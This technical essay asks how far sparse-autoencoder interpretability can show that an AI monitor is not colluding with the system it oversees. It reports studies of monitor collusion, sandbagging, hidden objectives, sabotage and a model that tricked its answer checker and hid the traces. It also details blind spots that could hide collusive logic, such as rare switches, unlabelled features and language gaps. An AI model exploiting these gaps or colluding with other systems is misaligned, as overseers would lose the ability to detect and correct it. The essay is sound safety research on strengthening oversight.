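Some gaps come from how dictionaries learn. In a dictionary with more features, a broad concept often splits into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting does little harm if the analyst can find and label all the pieces, but it can hide a concept's importance because each piece contributes less to the verdict than the whole did.

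Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

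The pressure to keep few features active causes absorption. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so the dictionary can store both facts in one feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature as with two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation with four known features, and found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those where a single feature completely replaces the general one.

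The same thing could happen to a feature labelled "harmful content". Suppose the monitor's dictionary also has a feature for code that copies passwords to an outside server. Such code is always harmful, so the general feature may stay off whenever the specific one is on. If the specific feature has no label, an analyst who looks only at the general one will conclude that the monitor did not recognise the harm and made an honest mistake. But the monitor's activations did contain information about the harm, which is part of what "knowingly" requires. A probe for harm on the original activations can reveal this, because it would detect harm in items where the labelled feature is off.

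Labels can also fail in unfamiliar languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected features of Gemma 3 27B that had labels about meaning and activated on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic script as in Latin script, although the two versions differed only in their letters. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne used English and Russian to select the features. Nothing in the labels indicated the problem. Someone trying to get harmful work past a monitor could look for such gaps.

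### Features that depend on the training run

Even an accurate label may describe a feature that would not appear if the analyst retrained the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. For Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features per dictionary, 42% were shared, and in a comparison of nine dictionaries, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

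Some of the features that did not recur had good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865, but the other dictionary had no similar feature. A single dictionary can lack an interpretable feature by chance, so the absence of a feature for authorship in one dictionary is weak evidence. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

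Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report partly reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never recurred were rarely active, and removing them harmed predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also lay within a region of the activation space that did recur, so the dictionaries seem to have divided the same region in different ways.

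However, the unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. These details matter little for predicting ordinary text, but a colluding monitor could use one to recognise the system it favours, for example from a signature or an odd formatting habit. Delisle and Tan found that top-ranked features can be unstable too, which is another reason to repeat the analysis with a second dictionary.

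Larger dictionaries do not solve these problems. They usually have less reconstruction error, but Paulo and Belrose found that fewer of their features recur, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Switching to a larger dictionary may therefore move part of the verdict score from the error nodes to features with less reliable labels. More training data does not reliably improve labels either, since Ghosh and colleagues found that label scores sometimes fell as the data increased.

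### Calculating the labelled share

The labelled share is the part of a verdict score's attribution that comes from features with tested descriptions. The analyst starts with each feature's contribution to the score, after moving any part that error nodes supplied to the error total. The calculation uses absolute values:

labelled share = total |contribution| of features whose labels pass ÷ total |contribution| of all features and error nodes

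The analyst should state the test before seeing the results. A reasonable test might require a label to correctly identify 90% of held-out passages in a balanced set, and the feature to activate on at least 80% of 50 new examples. Setting the feature to zero should also move the verdict score in the direction the graph predicts. The passages should come from the monitor's own inputs. These thresholds are illustrative, but any stated test is better than counting every feature with some text attached.

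Suppose 200 features contribute to the monitor's verdict on a harmful item. Of these, 190 have labels that pass the test, and the other ten have no label.

| Source | Towards flag | Towards pass | Net | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 labelled features | +2.1 | −0.9 | +1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 unlabelled features | +0.2 | −1.3 | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| Error nodes | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Verdict score | +2.4 | −2.6 | −0.2 (pass) | 5.0 |

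The analyst could truthfully report that 95% of the features have tested labels, but the labelled share of contributions is only 3.0/5.0, or 60%, because the ten unlabelled features have much larger contributions than the rest. For collusion, the column of contributions towards a pass matters most. Labelled features account for 0.9 of the 2.6 in that column, or 35%, so nearly two-thirds of what pushed the monitor to pass this item is unexplained.

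The share of the absolute total that comes from features with reliable labels also depends on the test for reliability. If features accounting for 0.8 of the 5.0 total had labels that passed on detection but failed on sensitivity, an analyst who required both would report 2.2/5.0, or 44%, instead of 3.0/5.0, or 60%. The reviewer should ask for the share under each part of the test.

Two things can make the explanation look more complete than it is. First, an error node enters the sum as one number, so opposing effects inside it cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value, while opposing features each count in full. Second, some labels describe only a feature's effect on the output. A feature labelled "promotes the word 'pass'" may satisfy every test and contribute a lot to the score, but its label doesn't explain why the monitor reached its verdict. The analyst should list such features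 separately and trace what activated them.

The closest published figures are the replacement scores for Birardi and Paulo's Dallas prompt, whose graph contained 1,182 features. The human analyst's 21 features were less than 2% of the total but gave a score of 0.30. The automatic method's 458 features were 39% of the total and gave 0.53. In both cases, the number of labelled features was a poor guide to how much they explained.

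### Which unlabelled features to examine first

An analyst who cannot examine every unlabelled feature should begin with those that do most to make the monitor pass harmful items. The analyst can first use the graph to rank features by their average contribution towards a pass on these items. The next step is to set the top features to zero one at a time, let the rest of the monitor recompute, and count how many passes become flags. Many small contributions can add up, so the analyst should also try removing all the lower-ranked features together.

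The analyst can make a second ranking of features by how strongly they respond to the author, reusing the matched pairs from the error swap and comparing each feature's activation within them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use a similar comparison between groups of prompts to find features for a language or topic. They correct for the number of features tested and discard differences that are too small to matter. Without the correction, testing 16,384 features at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 800 false leads. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same idea, that a feature which activates disproportionately on one class of text may represent something meaningful about that class.

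An analyst can combine the two rankings because the differences in contributions between paired items add up to the difference in their verdict scores. Suppose the monitor gives the item in the table a score of −0.2 when it comes from the monitored system and +1.0 when it comes from a stranger. If one unlabelled feature contributes −0.9 in the first case and nothing in the second, it accounts for three-quarters of the gap, and the analyst should examine it first.

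A label does not settle what such a feature does, because features with innocent-looking labels can also contribute to deception. The feature should stay in the unlabelled total if no label passes the test, or if it has two plausible meanings and the analyst cannot show which one applies to the item.

### Why the monitor should not label its own features

Some methods have a model describe its own features. Paulo and colleagues mention one that inserts a feature into the model's activations and prompts the model to explain it, which may take less compute than using a second model. If a monitor is suspected of collusion, this evidence would depend on the monitor's own honesty. A monitor that favours another system might describe a feature for that system's code as "well-organised Python". Even an honest monitor could fail to describe a distinction that it handles badly.

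Having a separate model score a label would catch one that is plainly false, but could miss one that is true but incomplete. If the monitored system usually writes well-organised Python, the innocent label would distinguish the feature's examples from random web text almost perfectly. It would fail only if the test included well-organised Python from other authors. The analyst should therefore choose inactive examples that resemble the active ones as closely as possible.

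The model that writes the labels should come from a different developer than the monitor and the system it watches, since models with similar training may share blind spots or loyalties. The model that scores the labels should be independent too. Karne used labels from two companies' models and found the same pattern with both. An analyst could easily repeat this check for the features that matter most to a verdict. People should then read the activating examples for those features, including some weak activations, where a second meaning is more likely to appear.

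## Deciding whether the remainder could hold collusive logic

Better labels and larger dictionaries shrink the remainder but don't eliminate it, so the reviewer has to decide whether what remains could make the monitor collude. That depends on what collusive logic would have to compute and how much of that computation the dictionary could miss.

### The steps of collusive logic

To pass a harmful item out of favouritism, the monitor has to do three things:

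- Recognise the source. Something in the monitor's activations must separate the favoured system's work from other work, whether by the author's name, its style or an agreed signal.
- Judge the item harmful. Without this step, the monitor is making a mistake rather than colluding.
- Lower the verdict score. The information about source and harm has to combine in a way that favours "pass" over "flag".

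Harm is the hardest of these to keep out of the dictionary. The monitor assesses harm in every item it reads, and its honest flags depend on the result, so a dictionary trained on the monitor's inputs has many examples of it to learn from. Shi and colleagues found safety features even in a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The reconstruction error may contain some of the information about harm, but probably not all of it.

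The dictionary could more easily lack a feature for recognising the favoured system's work. It may have no feature for a signal that appears in very few items, and it may also miss the system's style if that appears in nearly all of them. If every item in the analyst's sample came from the monitored system, a direction that marks its work would have nearly the same value throughout. That value would then be part of the average activation, which the FVU formula subtracts and the dictionary's bias reproduces, so the dictionary could explain 100% of the variance without a feature for the author. The sample therefore needs work from other authors too.

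The contributions in an attribution graph add up to the verdict score, so the last step of any collusive logic must be among them, though it may be unlabelled. The exception is logic that acts by changing where the monitor attends, which a graph with frozen attention does not trace.

If the harm features have good labels and the other two steps are in the remainder, the labelled features will favour flagging the item and the remainder will decide the verdict. An honest monitor could produce the same pattern if it had a good reason to pass the item that the dictionary failed to capture. The pattern therefore justifies further tests on the error but isn't evidence of collusion by itself.

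### How much room a variance figure leaves

Suppose the monitor contains a switch, meaning a mechanism that is off for nearly all inputs and shifts the activation when it is on. Let *p* be the fraction of inputs on which it is active, and let *r* be the length of the shift divided by the typical distance of an activation from the average. If the shift is unrelated to the rest of the variation and *p* is small, then

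increase in total variance ≈ *p* × *r*²

A switch that is active on 1 input in 10,000 and shifts the activation by its typical variation (*r* = 1) adds only 0.01% to the total variance. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance could therefore miss a hundred such switches entirely.

The remainder could hide a switch even more easily if the switch acts at a single token. Analysts usually average FVU over tokens, so a switch that acts only at the last token of one 2,000-token item in 10,000 affects 1 activation in 20 million. The same 1% could include 200,000 such activations. A low average FVU is therefore almost no evidence against a rare switch, however large its effect.

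Such a switch would be obvious on the inputs where it is active. If the squared error on an ordinary input is 1% of the total variance, the switch would raise it to about 101%, a hundredfold increase. If the analyst leaves out the dominant direction and uses a more realistic error of 20% of the remaining variance, a shift as large as the typical variation outside that direction would raise the error to 120%. An analyst who records the error for every input, instead of only the average, should notice this sixfold jump.

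This check works only if the analyst's data include an input that activates the switch. If 1 input in 10,000 does, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none, and the analyst would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Recording the reconstruction error on everything the monitor reads after deployment avoids the sampling problem but produces false alarms, because dictionaries also reconstruct unusual text badly. Suppose 1 ordinary item in 1,000 has an error as high as the switch would cause. A million items would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and 100 real ones. A team could read all 1,100, but it would read some of them after the harm was done.

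### Small shifts along a sensitive direction

A switch can work with a small shift if it acts along a direction to which the verdict is very sensitive. The last layer certainly has such a direction, because the verdict score is close to a linear function of the final activations. Earlier layers may have one too.

Suppose activations are typically 100 units from their average, and moving one unit along the sensitive direction changes the verdict score by 0.5. Lowering the score from +2 (flag) to −1 (pass) then takes a shift of six units. The squared length of this shift is 0.36% of the total variance, so it would raise an input's error from 1% to 1.36%, or from 10% to 10.36%. Error varies by more than that between ordinary inputs, so its size would not reveal the switch. Averaged over all inputs, a switch that is active on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.000036% of the total variance. A dictionary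 that explains 99% of the variance leaves 1% unexplained, which is enough for about 28,000 such switches.

To detect such a shift, the analyst has to measure the error by its effect on the verdict score. An attribution graph does this, and here the error would contribute −3. Whether −3 is unusual depends on how much the error contributes on ordinary items. If its contribution usually stays within about 0.3 of zero, −3 is an extreme outlier. If the contribution has a standard deviation of 1.5, −3 is only two standard deviations from zero, and about 2% of ordinary items would have a contribution at least as negative.

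### Why hiding would be difficult

Whether the remainder could hold collusive logic depends on what that logic would need to represent, as well as on the remainder's size. A colluding monitor would need concepts such as harm, authorship and concealment, most of which it already uses in its normal work. There is no obvious reason why training would produce a separate representation of harm for collusion. If the collusive logic reads the same directions as the honest logic, the dictionary's features for those directions should be active when the collusive logic runs.

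There is some evidence that concepts of this kind appear when a model misbehaves. Wiblin relays a case from Anthropic in which a model facing a hard cryptographic puzzle tried to trick the program that checked its answer, then deleted the traces. Features related to strategic manipulation were active as it ran the deletion commands. This is one case, found in a model that was already behaving suspiciously. Cases in which a model hid what it had done and no such feature was active would be much harder to notice, so examples like this can't establish how often the features fail to activate.

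The argument also requires the relevant features to exist as coherent directions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares dictionary designs for finding hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, notes that dictionaries could identify the related features under that condition. Even then, the dictionary may not find the right ones. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), some dictionaries trained on artificial data with known features reconstructed the data better than a dictionary made of the true features, even though their own features were mixtures that barely resembled the true ones. If the monitor's dictionary has the same fault, nobody will be able to detect it from the dictionary's low error.

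A further weakness is that a monitor can have good reasons to represent who wrote a program and, separately, whether the program is harmful. Collusion depends on how the monitor combines these concepts, which it could do inside one feed-forward block without any additional concept. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect features for source and harm to be active on a collusive pass, but weaker reason to expect a feature that means "collusion".

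### Whether sabotage must trigger a known feature

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case that relies on a stronger version of this argument. It covers sabotage by AI models in general, including attempts to undermine oversight. The argument is that a model could not carry out sabotage without activating features that developers already know about and monitor, which would lead them to examine the session in detail. The sketch is explicitly preliminary, and it describes the evidence a developer would need without reporting that anyone has it.

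The evidence would come from test models with planted sabotage. If switching off a feature stops the sabotage in these models, the developer would conclude that the feature causes it. In *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter objected that this result falls well short of showing that the feature is necessary. An unknown combination of other features might also produce sabotage, the developer might have missed some relevant features, or the model might use a mechanism that features describe badly. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models improve, since more capable models could find more ways to commit sabotage.

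Another participant replied that the evidence could still be strong if the developer found a feature that was necessary in every case of sabotage, across a diverse and realistic set of test models, and found it with very little searching on those cases. The participant would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model. That, combined with convincing proof of what the model had done and a shutdown, would reduce the risk more than fivefold. But the participant thought such a feature was unlikely to exist. Other worries were that it might raise too many false alarms, and that the test models themselves might cooperate to mislead the developer.

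The 80% is a personal judgement, not a measurement. It also can't be compounded over many attempts, because the feature's misses may not be independent. If a monitor colludes on 20 items and its collusion doesn't use the feature, the feature will probably miss all 20. If it instead had an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, it would almost certainly catch at least one.

Neither participant thinks that switching off a feature in a few test models would justify near-certainty, so the objection and the reply agree more than they seem to. A third commenter guessed that after success on three test models, the chance of complete failure in deployment would still be about one in three. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from few trials, gives one in five. Either figure is far too high to support a claim that sabotage is impossible without an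 alarm.

Finding the features is also a problem. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that a feature for something like the intent to carry out a harmful plan should almost never be active in normal use. Dictionaries generally learn only from what occurs in their training data, so the developer would have to obtain examples some other way and hope that the resulting feature also works in deployment. One of its suggested test cases is an oversight model that colludes with the model it watches.

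A reply to Goldowsky-Dill on behalf of the sketch called finding such features an open problem. It suggested that a rule about several features, or about a circuit, might work where no single feature is reliable enough. For example, the rule might require a feature for harmful intent to be active and features for a fictional character's thoughts to be inactive.

A rule of this kind suits a monitor because harm features are not rare there. The analyst could examine every item on which strong harm features are active but the verdict is "pass". Many of these passes would be correct, such as those for a security team's own test code, so the rule would only find candidates for collusion. It does not need a feature that means "collusion", but it would miss any item whose harm the labelled features do not represent.

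### Features that are causal but not necessary

A small experiment shows that a feature can clearly affect a model's output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The study measured output as the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, which resembles a verdict score.

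Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on 2,000 of these prompts, using activations from layer 9 at the last token. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer. Removing one such feature lowered the score by an average of 0.67 on prompts with its name and had almost no effect on other prompts, so the features are causal. But removing fifteen of them together lowered the average score only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts.

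This is weaker evidence of backup routes than the number fifteen suggests. The ten most selective features belonged to ten different names, so on any one prompt the analyst probably removed only one or two features for the right answer. Still, an alarm that relied on one feature for a name or a favoured author would miss cases in which the model reached that name or author by another route.

In the study, the full dictionary explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, while the fifteen features that Munigety had interpreted explained 31%. A reader who took the 99.7% to describe the interpreted features would overestimate their coverage by a factor of about three.

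Other results suggest that a known feature might not keep working when the inputs change. When Munigety reworded the prompts, ten features still activated reliably, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. On eight names absent from the dictionary's training data, the most active features were three that had not stood out before, rather than any of those ten. If a monitor's dictionary behaved the same way, the features an analyst found by testing one favoured system might not be the relevant ones for another.

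Among the ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish a trend, but an analyst who examined only the features most specific to an author could be examining the wrong ones. The model, task and dictionary were very small, as Munigety acknowledges, so the figures may not apply to a modern monitor. Even if they don't, an analyst would still need to test whether a feature is necessary, separately from whether it has an effect.

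### Searches that cover part of the computation

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, gives a hypothetical example close to a reviewer's situation. Researchers report finding no deception circuit, but their analysis covered only 30% of the model's computation, so one could be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that these percentages can be measured, which is a large assumption because there is no agreed unit for an amount of computation.

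Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor contains collusive logic. Suppose also that the logic, if present, is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the search would certainly find it in the part it covers. Finding nothing in 30% of the computation then lowers the probability from 10% to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%, so the search provides only weak evidence that the monitor contains no collusive logic.

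In their second example, a safety team examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The conclusion doesn't follow, because features with seemingly benign descriptions can also influence deceptive behaviour. In a monitor, a feature labelled "well-organised Python" could carry the collusive logic. That logic would then be counted in the labelled share, not the remainder.

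Barez and colleagues also warn that a dictionary may reconstruct the model's activations accurately while computing them differently. The same problem applies to any stand-in for the original model, so finding no deception circuit in the stand-in does not show that the original lacks one. The stand-in can also vary with the test. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran models on reconstructed activations, they kept only the most active features on each input, whether or not the dictionary normally worked that way. A reviewer should check that the splice test and the list of labelled features used the same rule for keeping features.

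An explanation can also pass many tests and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained to perform group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. A second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a monitor, and the researchers were trying to explain everything the networks did.

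They advise reporting what fraction of the behaviour, features or computation the analysis examined, and wording the result to match. For example, an analyst might write that the search found no deception circuit among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores. They also recommend combining such an analysis with behavioural and adversarial tests rather than treating it as sufficient. For a monitor, the narrower wording lets a reviewer ask directly about the other 90% of nodes and edges.

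### Formal bounds on the error

All the checks so far use particular inputs, so a reviewer might prefer a proof that covers every input of a given kind. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide the first such formal guarantees for the dictionaries used on language models. How easily the active features change motivated their work. In five small open models, they took the 20 most active features on a sentence and searched for the changes that rewording could cause. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either.

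For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the lowest feature overlap found averaged 0.37 across layers (about 11 of 20 features shared) when one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.13 (about 5 of 20) when the whole sentence was rephrased. Gemma 2 2B's sparse autoencoders were more stable, at 0.78 and 0.54. In one example, a reader of the features would have blocked a request about growing a biological sample, but after a small change in the activations, the biological features were no longer among the most active. The researchers found that change by searching near a reworded request's activations, so a real sentence might not produce it.

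Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed on 21% of the one-word replacements, and features that describe a model accurately should change when its computation does. Ladner and Althoff therefore treat the reconstruction's accuracy as a separate question.

They define a region of activations around an input, large enough to include the effects of rewording. A sparse autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on that region if

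largest |entry of (activation − reconstruction)| ≤ δ for every activation in the region

For a transcoder, the condition applies to the difference between its output and that of the feed-forward block it replaces. An algorithm can check this condition when the region is a box, meaning that each entry varies independently within a fixed range. Their main theorem states that the algorithm is sound, so whenever it confirms a value of δ, no activation in the region, tested or not, has a larger error. The Lean proof checker verified the steps they added to existing verification methods. The algorithm may fail to confirm a true bound, so the smallest δ it confirms can be higher than the true maximum error. Searching for bad cases gives a lower limit, and the true maximum lies between the two.

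For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the algorithm typically confirmed a δ below 1. Rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. Both the bounds and the errors that the search found got worse at later layers, so the trend is not just a weakness of the proof method. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. Transcoders generally had larger errors than sparse autoencoders.

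Retraining the layer-6 sparse autoencoder to keep its error small over the whole region reduced the confirmed bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But the algorithm could guarantee that a feature would stay in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 most active features, so an accurate reconstruction does not ensure a stable explanation.

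To apply such a bound to a monitor, an analyst has to convert it into a change in the verdict score. If the later layers respond linearly, the error can change the score by at most δ times the sum of the score's absolute sensitivities to each entry. Suppose the activation has 768 entries, as in GPT-2, and the average absolute sensitivity is 0.02. A δ of 1 would allow a change of up to 15.4, enough to reverse almost any verdict. A δ of 0.1 would allow up to 1.5, so the error at that layer could not reverse a score of −2 on any input in the region. This would rule out a reversal caused by even a small error along a sensitive direction, which a variance figure cannot do. A proof would also have to bound the nonlinear behaviour of the later layers.

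The guarantee would still have large gaps. It covers only regions around inputs the analyst chose, so it misses any signal that appears in none of them. It also covers one layer at a time. Joining the layers into a proof for the whole model requires each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and the region at layer 6 of GPT-2 was about five times too small. Most importantly, Ladner and Althoff warn that a faithful dictionary may still have too few features to represent something unsafe. They suggest that an error that stays large despite retraining is a sign that the dictionary needs more features.

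### What coverage can exclude

Different measures of coverage rule out different forms of collusive logic. In the table, "yes" means that a good result on the measure would be strong evidence that the logic does not determine the verdict. The last two columns apply only to items the analyst has examined, and the last one assumes that the analyst has traced error through the labelled features.

| Form of the logic | Low average FVU | Low error on the item | Remainder too small to change the item's verdict |
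|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift on many inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large shift on rare inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small shift along a sensitive direction | No | No | Yes |
| Feature with a true but incomplete label | No | No | No |
| Change in where the monitor attends | No | No | No, if the graph freezes attention |

The first row follows from the variance formula. A switch that is active on 5% of inputs with *r* = 1 adds about 5% to the variance, so a dictionary that explains 99% of the variance cannot omit it. The last two rows are "no" throughout because coverage measures how much the explanation accounts for, and features can fully account for a verdict even if their descriptions omit the relevant fact.

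Coverage of the verdict score is therefore much more informative than coverage of variance, but even high coverage doesn't by itself mean that collusion is unlikely. Suppose the reviewer with a 10% prior again finds nothing, this time in a search that covers 95% of the verdict score on the items that matter. If collusive logic is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability of collusion falls to about 0.6%. But a dictionary is worst at representing rare and unfamiliar things, and an agreed signal would be both. If the reviewer thinks collusive logic would have a 90% chance of being in the uncovered 5%, the probability falls only to 9%. The reviewer can't choose between these two assumptions from the coverage figure. Choosing requires direct tests of the error, and trials on monitors in which someone has planted collusion and knows where it should appear in the explanation.

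## Testing the analysis on monitors with planted collusion

An analyst may fail to recognise collusion even when coverage is high. To measure directly how often this happens, a separate team trains some copies of the monitor to collude, mixes them with clean copies and gives the analyst the set without revealing which is which. The analyst examines each copy with the same dictionary and procedure used on the real monitor, and reports whether it colludes. The miss rate is the share of colluding copies reported as clean, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies reported as colluding.

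Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. The closest studies planted collusion in groups of AI agents or other hidden behaviours in single models.

### Building the test monitors

The planted copies should pass harmful work from one chosen system and flag equally harmful work from others. The training team should confirm this on matched items before the test begins. The clean copies need as much extra training as the planted ones, because otherwise the analyst could pick out the planted copies just by noticing which had changed.

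The analyst might also identify the planted copies from their verdicts, without learning anything from the dictionary. Mohsin and Rahman (2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*) studied groups of language model agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In some groups, one or more agents had secret instructions to push for an option that the evidence did not support. A rule that only checked for votes for that option identified successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. A test of monitors should therefore include a second group of analysts who work from the verdicts alone. If they find as many planted copies as the analysts with the dictionary do, the dictionary did not help identify the copies.

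The easiest way to make a monitor collude is to put an instruction in its prompt, but the analyst may then find the instruction rather than the collusion. To test for this, Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained with the method published in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's best probe separated them perfectly, but it had mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude. Its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the agents' private messages from the text. In a second task, where a review board decided whether to merge flawed code, it fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

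Planted collusion should therefore be trained into the monitor's weights. Mohsin and Rahman also trained agents to collude without any instruction in their prompts. These agents voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, while agents with comparable honest training never did. Probes trained only on instructed agents still separated the trained colluders from the honest agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging because it suggests that a collusive goal can be visible in the activations wherever it came from. However, the probes may have responded to some other trace that the training examples left in the colluders.

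Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, come closer to a dictionary method. They describe activations using directions that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to produce, so the directions need no separate labelling. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest directions, compared with 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions. Only the colluding agents had been told to collude, so the comparison cannot show whether the words reflect that instruction or a decision to collude. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. It did well when all the agents had the same role, but was near chance (0.519) when their roles differed, as they do between a monitor and the system it watches.

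### Blind audits of models with hidden behaviours

Much of the work on single models follows a blind game that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the approval of reward models and to conceal this objective, then had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active dictionary features helped teams identify it. Inspecting features was only one of several techniques, so the result does not show that it would have been enough alone. The game had no benign models designed to mislead the teams, so it was a weak test of false alarms.

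Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, then trained them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated varied passages for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Dictionary features gave little benefit on any type of model.

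Features did help in one case, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 for a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, though three other tools reached 14 or 15. Another model cheated on programming tests, and the features correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator never worked out what the model was doing. An audit can fail even when the dictionary contains the right evidence, so a test with planted collusion has to include the analyst.

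One behaviour resembled favouritism towards a source, in that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that examined the model's internals helped find it. Having the model write messages in the user's place revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The failure of the internal tools is discouraging for dictionary methods, but the investigator saw features from only 50 general prompts at one layer, and the favouritism may not have been active on any of them.

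A red team prepared five models for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. The other three were benign and meant to cause false alarms. One overused double negatives, one switched languages while reasoning, and one was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing.

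The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every benign model, including the padded copy, even though it had the original for comparison. It trusted one of the real sandbaggers. Deception probes had correctly singled out that model, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The team was then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 person-hours it had two of the five right.

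The blue team did not use a dictionary. Afterwards, knowing which two models were sandbagging, the researchers applied a public dictionary to both. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature during tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. A blinded analyst could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers were divided on whether the dictionary would have helped the blue team.

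Anthropic's own audit went better, but the problem was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor's confidence that a model was a saboteur was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

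The automated agent's own report and scores identified only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts usually flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. An analyst who averages over a monitor's items could miss a few collusive passes in the same way. The benign models also misbehaved at times, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The audit examined behaviour and used no dictionary, so it is useful here mainly as an example of the design.

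### What a perfect record proves

If the analyst's true miss rate is *m*, the probability of catching all of *n* independent planted monitors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The approximation is slightly too high when *n* is small.

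| Planted monitors, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

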